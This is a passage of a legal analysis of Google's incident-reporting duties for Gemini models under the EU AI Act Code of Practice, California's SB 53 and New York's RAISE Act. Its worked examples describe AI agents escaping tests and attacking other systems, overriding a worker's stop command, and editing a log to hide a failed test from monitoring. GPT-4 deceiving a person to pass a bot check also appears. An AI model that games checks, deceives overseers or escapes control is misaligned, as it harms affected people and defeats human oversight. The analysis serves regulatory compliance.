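Under both the Code and the Commission's approach to the template, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis argues that this gives a provider less reason to argue that a doubtful event falls below the threshold. But act legal says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the first report according to the harm.

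| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

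A provider has longer to report a death than a cyberattack. The rules do not explain why, but a likely reason is that an attack may still be spreading.

Most of the scheme resembles Article 73 of the Act, which applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. According to Gazeta Prawna, the Article 73 deadlines are two days for the most serious cases, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest. It mentions none for cybersecurity, so the Code's drafters appear to have taken the other three deadlines from Article 73 and added the five-day category themselves.

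The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not define. The deadlines probably include weekends, because Measure 9.3 refers only to "days", while other parts of the chapter use "business days" to mean working days.

The Code has no rule for choosing between categories when an incident falls into several, but each deadline applies independently, so a provider that meets the shortest will also meet the others. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the provider can cover them in one report, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

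After the first report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It then has 60 days to send a final report with all nine kinds of information. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider has no deadline for resolving the incident.

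### What starts the clock

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, not when it first learns of the incident. Article 73 is stricter on this point, because its 15 days run from the day the provider learns of the serious incident, according to Gazeta Prawna.

The Code sets a low standard for linking the model to the harm. A signatory must report if its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if it has established such a link or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". The Code attaches no percentage to that phrase. On an ordinary reading, it requires more than a bare possibility and much less than proof, so a provider would often have to report while it was still investigating.

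**Example – A blackout and a late discovery**

Suppose attackers use a Gemini agent to break into an electricity company on 1 March and damage its control equipment beyond repair. Google's staff read about the resulting blackout the next day, but nothing they read connects it with Gemini. On 9 March the electricity company sends Google the logs of the agent's commands.

The time limit for Google's first report runs from 9 March. Google must send the report by 11 March because the attack caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For the cybersecurity breach alone, it would have had until 14 March. If Google reports on 11 March, its first update is due by 8 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, its final report is due by 19 June.

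The two tests can be met at different times. Suppose Google knows from the first day that a Gemini agent was running on a hospital's computers during a failure, but has no reason to think the agent caused it. Three weeks later, new logs give Google reason to suspect that it did. Under a literal reading of the Code, the deadline ran from the first day and has already passed. The AI Office would probably count from the day Google first suspected the agent, or accept that the circumstances were exceptional, but the Code does not settle this.

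The awareness test also benefits a provider that doesn't look very hard for incidents. Measure 9.1 is the main safeguard against this, since a signatory that ignored press reports about its own model would be breaking that part of the commitment.

The Commission has written at more length about incidents involving high-risk systems. It published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported. But the European Commission (2025) says the draft does not cover the duty in Article 55(1)(c), and the law firm Freshfields confirms this in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Lawyers can still use the draft to argue by analogy, since the two duties share a definition of a serious incident and have similar causal tests. The draft does not bind the AI Office when it reads a report about a Gemini model.

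*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that an incident involves a single system and has a single cause. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. The Code is somewhat better suited to such cases because it covers indirect involvement. If a Gemini agent and another company's agent together caused a serious incident, each provider could have to report it. But each would first have to notice its own model's part, which may be hard when it can see only one side of the exchange.

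### Cyberattacks and stolen weights

The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, although a breach is not one of the four outcomes listed in Article 3(49). It is unclear whether Google must report a breach that leads to none of those outcomes.

The Code's category covers the exfiltration of model weights, which the glossary defines as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. An intrusion would therefore qualify even if the intruder opened the files without copying them. The glossary also explains that "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers, so the category extends beyond cyberattacks and stolen weights.

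On a narrow reading, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Measure 9.3 sets timelines for reporting serious incidents, and the glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions. Many breaches would still qualify. One that exposed medical records could infringe data protection duties, which protect a fundamental right, and one that wiped a company's servers could do serious harm to property. The theft of model weights fits the definition less easily, because the thief may damage nothing, and if a person copies the files, it is doubtful that any AI system has malfunctioned.

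On a broad reading, Google must report a serious breach even if no other harm follows. The measure lists such a breach, in the same grammatical form as death and the disruption of infrastructure, as something a model's involvement can lead to. The drafters also ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Stolen weights are an obvious systemic risk, because the thief can remove the model's safeguards. If Google reported the theft only after someone misused the weights, the report would come too late to be of much use.

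The narrow reading better describes what the Act requires, since a voluntary code cannot expand a statute. But Google has signed the Code, which names the theft of model weights and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. If Google did not report such a theft, it would struggle to claim that it had followed the Code.

### Near misses

The Code requires signatories to use information about near misses, but it does not make a near miss reportable by itself. The AI Act does not mention near misses.

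Hennis counts three places where near misses appear. Signatories use them, among other information, to identify systemic risks. Near misses can also be a reason for a signatory to reassess its safety framework, if they suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. Finally, they can be a reason to update the model report that it sends to the AI Office. Hennis overlooks a fourth place, Measure 9.2, which gives data on near misses as an example of the patterns that belong in a full incident report.

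The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss mainly through a report about a related serious incident or an updated report on the model. Neither is subject to the deadlines in Measure 9.3. If an engineer stopped a Gemini agent just before it shut down a power station, Google would have to consider the event in its own risk assessment, but it would not have to send the AI Office an incident report within two days.

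### Incidents during testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models from the Act until they are released on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

This matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. If an unreleased Google model escaped from a test and damaged another company's systems, Google could argue that the Act did not apply. It could not argue this for a model already on the market, even if the incident happened in Google's own laboratory.

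Other parts of the Act, and the Code, however, suggest that the reporting duty also covers incidents during development. Under Recital 115, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Article 55 itself requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Commitment 9 of the Code applies along the entire model lifecycle, and the chapter's recitals make clear that this includes development before release.

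These passages don't settle the matter. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and the Code has even less authority. The provisions could be reconciled by reading the duties as covering a model's development only once the provider has put that model on the market. One could also argue that a test no longer counts as a test once the model starts attacking other people's computers. The exception for real-world conditions gives that view some support, but it was probably written for planned trials, whereas an agent that breaks out of a closed test reaches the real world by accident.

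OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about incidents in testing before the public knew, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies evidently thought this prudent, but the law may not have required it, because a company can report an incident without accepting that it had to. The legal commentary *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

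It is uncertain whether the law requires Google to report serious incidents involving an unreleased Gemini model, but the Code fairly clearly commits it to do so. Signatories agree to report serious incidents along the entire lifecycle, which is hard to read as excluding the period before release.

### What Google's signature changes

As a signatory, Google can rely on the Code to show that it complies, but Article 55(2) allows this only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard prepared at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Following the Code creates no such presumption, and the Code's opening objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

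Meeting the Code's deadlines does not guarantee that Google has complied with the Act, which requires it to report without undue delay. If Google learned that a Gemini model had caused a death and had all the facts on the first day, the AI Office could still ask why it waited until the tenth. Missing a deadline would not automatically breach the Act, but Google would have to show that it had still reported without undue delay. The AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

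A company that has not signed the Code would probably face the same deadlines, because the Act does not define "undue delay" and the Code is the obvious place for the AI Office to look for a definition.

Within five business days of approving a safety framework or an update to it, signatories must also give the AI Office access to the full, unredacted text. The public version can be a summary, so the AI Office may have a more detailed account of how Google handles incidents than the one in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework.

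## What must Google report to California's emergency services office?

SB 53 gives Google 15 days to tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models. Deciding whether an incident qualifies is harder than applying the deadline, because the definition leaves out several kinds of serious harm, and legislators narrowed it a week before they passed the bill.

Section 22757.11(d) of the statute, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of incident:

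- a death or bodily injury that results from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or from their alteration or theft
- harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk
- a death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control of a frontier model
- a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

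The reporting duty applies whether or not Google has released the model. SB 53 has no general exclusion for research and testing like the one in the EU's AI Act, and the report must state whether the incident arose from internal use. However, incidents early in training may not be covered, because a Gemini model whose training has not yet passed 10^26 operations may not count as a frontier model.

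### Stolen weights and loss of control

Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model must be reported only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm to one person is enough, and an injury need not be serious. The statute uses "serious injury" when it defines catastrophic risk, so the omission of "serious" here looks deliberate, and a broken wrist would probably qualify.

Property damage alone does not make a loss of control reportable in California. If a Gemini agent escaped its operator's control and wiped a company's servers, Google would not have to report this to California as a loss of control. It might have to tell the EU's AI Office, because the European definition includes serious harm to property. The California statute doesn't define bodily injury, but the phrase ordinarily means physical injury, so purely psychological harm would probably not qualify. The EU's Code of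 Practice does cover serious harm to mental health.

The statute does not define "loss of control" either. Elsewhere it refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests that a customer's loss of control counts as well as Google's. "Loss" is also broader than "evading", because people can lose control of a machine that has simply malfunctioned. An agent that causes a death by ignoring a pharmacist's order to stop fits the words fairly well, but a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, which a nurse then gives, fits them badly because nobody lost control of the chatbot.

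Causation is difficult to establish when weights are stolen, because the theft must "result in" the death or injury. A thief would normally have to use the model before anyone got hurt, and that could take months.

**Example – A theft in March and an injury in June**

Suppose a thief copies a Gemini model's weights, and Google discovers this on 5 March. Google does not have to report the theft to California because nobody has been hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it would probably have to report the theft to the AI Office by 10 March.

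In June, the thief uses the model to tamper with infusion pumps at a clinic, injuring a patient. Google learns of the connection on 1 July. If the theft "resulted in" the injury, Google must report to Cal OES by 16 July. Google could argue that the injury resulted from the later attack, not the theft, but that argument would exclude almost every theft of weights from the definition.

SB 53 has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which applies to its whistleblower rules. Under that definition, a theft of model weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss. The contrast makes it hard to read property damage into the reporting duty, although the difference may be a drafting accident.

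### How large must a catastrophic harm be?

A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
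- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, an incident involving a chemical or biological weapon meets the definition only if it also threatens harm on the required scale. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this condition, summarising the definition as 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in theft or damage.

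The rule on cyberattacks excludes attacks carried out under human supervision, so it would not cover a criminal gang directing a Gemini model step by step through a $2 billion attack on a bank. In July 2025 the bill still covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). Google's cyber CCL concerns this kind of assistance, so an attack could bring about the danger that the CCL describes without being a critical safety incident.

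The law excludes some risks, including those from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Property can be intangible, however, so the loss of trade secrets could count towards the $1 billion.

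One kind of reportable incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The statute does not specify whether the harm must be as large as that described in its definition of catastrophic risk.

On the stricter reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties, so an incident that hurts ten people would not qualify. The July analysis supports this reading, because the committee wrote that the high threshold meant the bill would capture "only the most dire situations".

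Under the broader reading, any harm is enough if it came from a risk of the required size. The threshold is part of the definition of the risk, and the law sets no minimum for "harm" itself. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to inform authorities of emerging risks. Requiring a report only after more than 50 casualties would serve that purpose poorly.

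The choice makes no difference when an agent escapes control and injures someone, since that is reportable anyway. It matters for misuse.

**Example – A chemical weapon that injures ten people**

Suppose a terrorist uses expert-level help from a Gemini model to build a chemical weapon that could kill hundreds of people, but the weapon partly fails and injures ten. Nobody has stolen the model's weights or lost control of the model, and the model has not deceived Google.

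On the stricter reading, Google owes California no report. On the broader reading, it must report within 15 days.

The stricter reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but in this case it leads to a result that few legislators can have wanted. Cal OES has not said on its reporting page which reading applies. Google would be wise to report such an event whichever reading it prefers, because otherwise it would have to defend a technical argument after a chemical attack, and the report is short.

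### Why deception needs no injury

A developer learns of many failures through its own monitoring. If a model can defeat that monitoring, the developer may miss a failure that injures people. This is the most likely reason legislators included deception, though they did not record one. In its later analysis of 11 September 2025, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly committee quoted a warning by Governor Newsom's expert working group that capable systems may learn to circumvent oversight. It also listed examples from research settings. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision so that a human worker would help it pass a test meant to block bots.

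A deception is reportable only if it is directed at the developer, so a Gemini agent that misled a hospital to escape the hospital's monitoring would not qualify unless it also deceived Google. The deception must also be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, so an agent that lied to a Google employee about the weather would not qualify.

The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself. Researchers run such tests routinely, and a duty to report every deception they elicit would discourage testing and overwhelm Cal OES with paperwork. The exclusion does not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its coding or hacking ability.

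The last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to apply because the statute gives no baseline for the increase. Google could compare the risk with its own estimate before the incident, with the risk from its previous model, or with the risk from a similar model that behaved honestly. The first comparison seems the most sensible because it would show whether the incident revealed a danger Google had not known about.

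**Example – An agent that hides a failed test**

A Gemini agent is writing software inside Google. Its code fails a test, and the agent edits the log so that Google's monitoring system records a pass.

This is deception of the developer, and it happened outside any evaluation designed to provoke it. Whether Google must report it depends on what it shows about catastrophic risk. A clumsy change to one log probably shows little. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agent had gained control of a monitoring system that also covered more dangerous work, and had hidden this for weeks.

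Deception counts as this kind of incident only if the developer finds that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the catastrophe need not happen. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* overstates the test by saying it requires an accurate prediction of mass casualties or extreme financial damage.

### How legislators narrowed the definition

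The bill that the Assembly committee considered in July 2025 would have made many more events reportable.

| Event | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic risk that materializes | Risk of more than 100 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Same wording for the incident, but more than 50 casualties |
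| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or damage to property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable without a risk test | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model first reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Reportable under an amendment agreed in July | Not included |

The lower casualty figure widened the definition of catastrophic risk, while the other changes narrowed it. Legislators also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so the harm must now come from a single incident. A long series of separate thefts could cost more than $1 billion without qualifying.

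The dropped threshold category would have required a developer to report when a model first reached a threshold for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk in the developer's own safety protocol. Its loss matters a great deal for Google, which would probably have had to tell the state when a Gemini model first reached a CCL, even if nobody had been harmed. When the committee discussed thresholds, it quoted Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a later revision might reach the CCL.

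The requirement of actual harm for stolen weights was added to the bill on 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and the Senate approved the changes the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The official explanation for limiting reports to incidents "that actually result in harm" is brief. In its September analysis, the Assembly committee listed the change among amendments meant "to address opposition concerns". A floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the list without explaining the change. In the part of their letter that both documents quote, business groups object to the deadline, the penalties and the summaries of internal risks, but they do not ask for an injury requirement.

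A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told San Francisco Public Press that the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener spoke to TechNet, a trade group. Google took no public position on the bill. Wiener later said he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it could not answer questions about who had asked for particular edits. This is good evidence of a compromise with industry, but no one has publicly argued for this part of it.

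One argument for requiring an injury before a breach must be reported is that it gives companies a clear test and spares the state from reading about every minor breach of a server that holds model weights. The argument is weakest for outright theft. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Google may have known about the theft for months before the first injury.

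### Proposals to widen it again

State officials began to reconsider the definition in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other companies' systems. Governor Newsom ordered two agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The order implies that he thought the existing law did not reliably cover such attacks.

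The recommendations appeared on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include wider incident reporting and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. These are proposals, so the enacted definition applies until the Legislature changes it.

No state body is required to keep the definition up to date. The California Department of Technology's annual review of SB 53 covers only the terms that determine which models and developers the law applies to.

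### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

The statute clearly counts the 15 days from the day the developer discovers the critical safety incident, although the Assembly committee's summary gives the period as 15 days "of the incident". If Google discovers an incident a year after it happens, it must still report it, and has the full 15 days to do so.

The statute does not define discovery. Since an event often becomes a critical safety incident only when someone is hurt, a developer that knows of the event but not of the injury has probably not discovered the incident. A developer that knows all the facts but is still debating whether they meet the definition has a weaker argument, because otherwise it could postpone the deadline by prolonging its legal review. The statute also lacks the European rule that a reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough to start the deadline running, so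 Google could probably investigate for longer before California's deadline began.

Business groups complained that the 15-day deadline allowed no flexibility for investigation, because a company might not know all the facts by then. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting a developer file an amended report when it learns more. Amendments are optional, and SB 53 does not require the regular updates or the final report on the cause that the European Code requires.

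A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then disclose the incident to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. For an attack on a hospital in Los Angeles, that might be the local police or the FBI.

The Assembly committee proposed this rule in July 2025, when reports were still to go to the Attorney General. It doubted that the Attorney General could respond quickly to an imminent threat and thought law enforcement was better equipped to do so. The later switch to Cal OES did not change that reasoning. According to the committee's analyses, a developer that has alerted law enforcement must still send the ordinary report within 15 days. The statute is less explicit, but Google should assume it must do both.

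The statute's 24-hour deadline applies only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an agent has killed someone in a hospital and its operator has shut it down for good, there may be no imminent risk, in which case the 15-day deadline applies. If the same agent is still running in other hospitals, Google must report within 24 hours of discovering the danger. A list of duties in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) omits this distinction and gives the 24-hour deadline for any incident that "involves death or serious bodily injury".

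A serious weakness of the urgent duty is that it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. The committee's example was a developer discovering that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. If nobody has yet been harmed, that discovery does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident, however imminent the danger. On its text alone, SB 53 might not require Google to warn the police. Google would be reckless to rely on this, and the committee evidently expected a warning.

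### The report and the portal

Google must report the same four items in both American states: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. It does not have to name the cause, list the safeguards that failed or describe how it will prevent a repetition. The statute also does not expressly require Google to name the model, though a useful description would normally name it.

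The second item requires Google to take a legal position, because explaining why an incident qualifies means stating that it meets one of the definitions, for instance that Google's staff or a customer lost control of a Gemini model and that this caused an injury. SB 53 lacks the European provision that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company worried about a lawsuit might therefore hesitate to report a borderline case, even though the report is exempt from public records requests.

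Cal OES runs a secure reporting portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and links to it from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Both developers and members of the public can use the portal. For example, a hospital that suspected a Gemini agent had injured a patient could report the case without waiting for Google. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

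### Summaries of internal risk

The portal also accepts risk summaries, which Google must submit even if no incident has occurred. As a large frontier developer, Google must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless Google gives Cal OES another reasonable schedule in writing.

Internal use means the company's own use of a model, for example to write code or automate research. The Assembly committee considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, when there is no public report on it yet. An earlier version of the bill required companies to publish the assessments, but legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries. Cal OES must restrict access to staff who need to know.

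The duty covers "any assessment", so its value depends on how often and how thoroughly a company assesses itself. Google promises periodic risk assessments for any model that reaches its TCL for stealth and situational awareness. If an assessment covers catastrophic risk from internal use, Google would have to summarise it for Cal OES.

The state could also learn about some near misses from the summaries. If an agent inside Google tried to evade monitoring but the attempt did not meet the test for a reportable deception, it might still change Google's next assessment. Cal OES could then learn of the attempt up to three months later, but only if Google thought it important enough to mention in a summary. If an internal event is a critical safety incident, Google must report it separately within 15 days.

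### Could a federal rule replace the Californian one?

SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules. The document must set reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

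Designation would change Google's duties only if Google declared to Cal OES that it intended to comply through the federal document. Google would then satisfy the state's reporting rules to the extent that it met the federal ones, and failing to meet the federal ones would violate SB 53. Federal guidance with no legal force of its own could therefore become enforceable in California against a company that chose it. If the federal standard later became too weak, Cal OES would have to withdraw the designation.

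The substitute would cover only SB 53's incident-reporting section. Google would still have to publish its framework and send summaries of internal risk, because a different section requires those.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated a federal substitute for its own reporting requirement. Its reporting page mentioned none in August 2026, and there is little it could designate. Varona (2026) writes in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the November recommendations aim to close a federal oversight "gap". OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with international frameworks too, but the enacted provision covers only federal ones. Google must therefore report an incident to Cal OES even if it has already reported it to the EU's AI Office.

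Federal contracts could affect some reports even without a designation. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. San Francisco Public Press noted that the Department of Defense announced AI partnerships with four companies, including Google, in July 2025. If such a contract barred Google from disclosing an incident that occurred during military use, Google could argue that it did not have to report the incident to California. A general confidentiality clause might not be enough, because the conflict has to be strict and many such clauses allow disclosures that the law requires.

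## What will New York's 72-hour deadline add?

From 1 January 2027, New York will give Google 72 hours to report the kinds of incident that California gives it 15 days to report. The deadline comes from the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. That version also defined an incident much more broadly, but Governor Hochul and the legislature replaced the definition with California's before the law took effect.

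### The definition that legislators passed in 2025

The original Act required developers to report every "safety incident". Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, an online copy of the 2025 text, defines the term in two parts. The first is "a known incidence of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

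The second part did not require any harm. It covered four kinds of event, provided that the event "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- autonomous behaviour by a frontier model that no user had requested
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
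- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

This part would have made many near misses reportable. If an agent had broken out of a test and into another company's network without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have had to tell the state. But the developer could have argued that the escape didn't meet the condition about risk because it only confirmed a danger the developer already knew about.

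### What the amended Act counts

Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the Act or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a text that is largely California's but keeps several of New York's provisions.

New York's current definitions (New York State Senate, *§ 1420. Definitions*, 2026) list the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The doubts about California's wording, such as how large a "materialized" catastrophe must be, therefore apply in New York too. The case for the broader reading is slightly weaker in New York because the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, has no clause directing courts to construe it liberally.

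| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights that hurts nobody | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| Model acts on its own, or controls fail, and nobody is hurt | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer and showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control that injures one person | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable |
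| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers |
| Smaller models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the distillation cost over $5 million in computing | Not mentioned |

The amendment widened the reporting duty in one respect, by covering a single injury caused by a malfunctioning agent if the injury resulted from a loss of control. The original Act might not have covered such an injury, because it might reveal nothing about the risk of 100 casualties.

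The change in the last row of the table makes it unclear how many of Google's smaller Gemini models the Act covers. The original Act would have covered the more expensive distilled versions if their abilities were similar to those of the larger model, but the amendment dropped that rule.

In her December 2025 announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Governor Hochul described the agreed law as part of a "unified benchmark" with California. Bores said in the same announcement that the law went beyond SB 53 in significant ways. The two laws do define an incident similarly, but New York's deadline goes beyond SB 53's.

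Bores could also have cited the rules on published frameworks. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" critical safety incidents. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A framework that covers incident response in half a sentence is harder to defend under New York's wording.

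### When the 72 hours start

The deadline does not run from the incident itself. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of either of two events:

- it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred
- it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

The Act does not specify which event starts the 72 hours if the two happen on different days. The deadline almost certainly runs from the earlier one, since otherwise a developer could postpone it by never making a determination. The second trigger appears to depend on the facts the developer has learned, even if its staff have not drawn the right conclusion from them.

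The governor's announcement mentioned only the first trigger, as did two lawyers, Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. A company that relied on either could miss its deadline while still deciding whether an incident had occurred. Infobae reports that the state's own guidance gives both triggers.

A reasonable belief must cover every part of the definition. If Google knows that a Gemini agent has escaped a customer's control but has no reason to think anyone was hurt, it does not yet have grounds to believe that a reportable loss of control has occurred. The deadline would start when it learned of an injury.

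**Example – An email on a Friday evening**

Suppose a warehouse in Buffalo uses a Gemini agent to run its conveyor belts. On Wednesday 3 March 2027, a worker stops a belt to clear a jam. The agent overrides the command and restarts the belt, which crushes the worker's hand. At 6 pm on Friday 5 March, the warehouse emails Google's customer support team an account of the injury and the agent's logs.

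Google probably now knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so its report is due by 6 pm on Monday 8 March. If its lawyers first see the email at nine that morning, they have nine hours left. Waiting until Wednesday to determine that the event was a loss of control would not give them another 72 hours. California's deadline would be 20 March if Google discovered the incident on the Friday.

The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Google could argue that it learned of the incident only when someone with the right expertise read the email, but a regulator would have good reason to reject that argument, because accepting it would reward slow internal communication. The reporting section makes no exception for weekends or public holidays.

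### What Google must send, and to whom

The first report contains the same four items as California's, and later amendments are again optional.

The report goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The original Act would have sent reports to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*. DIGIT must consider sending a report to the attorney general and may forward it to other government bodies. The emergency services division might therefore learn of an incident later than under the original Act, or not at all.

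The department already requires the financial businesses it regulates to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, according to *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* by Big I New York, an association of insurance agents. That deadline starts only when a business determines that an incident has occurred. The RAISE Act is stricter because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred also starts its deadline.

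As in California, a developer has only 24 hours to warn the police or another appropriate authority if it finds that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. That deadline would apply in the warehouse example if Google discovered that the same agent was still running belts elsewhere and could injure more workers.

According to Infobae, DIGIT's guidance is that this urgent notice does not replace the ordinary 72-hour report, so Google would have to send both. The Act's wording could suggest otherwise, because it makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the urgent one.

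Like California's duty, New York's covers unreleased models, but only those with some connection to New York. An unreleased Gemini model that Google built and ran entirely elsewhere would fall outside the Act, even if the model caused an injury during testing.

Like Cal OES, DIGIT can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, but developers that use this option must send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it.

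### Registration and rules

Counsel Stack's copy of the original Act gives a start date of 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that moved it to 1 January 2027. The original reporting duty may therefore have been legally in force for about a week before the amendment repealed it.

Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The statement lists a main contact and two substitutes to answer the state's inquiries. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, so the public can check whether Google has filed.

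Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, a requirement similar to California's. The department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review. A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

DIGIT can adopt further rules, and the Act suggests some subjects for them, including the information developers provide after a critical safety incident, so the four-item report may be only the minimum. The department had published guidance and opened its portal by November 2026, but it does not appear to have adopted any regulations on incidents.

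### What Google needs in place beforehand

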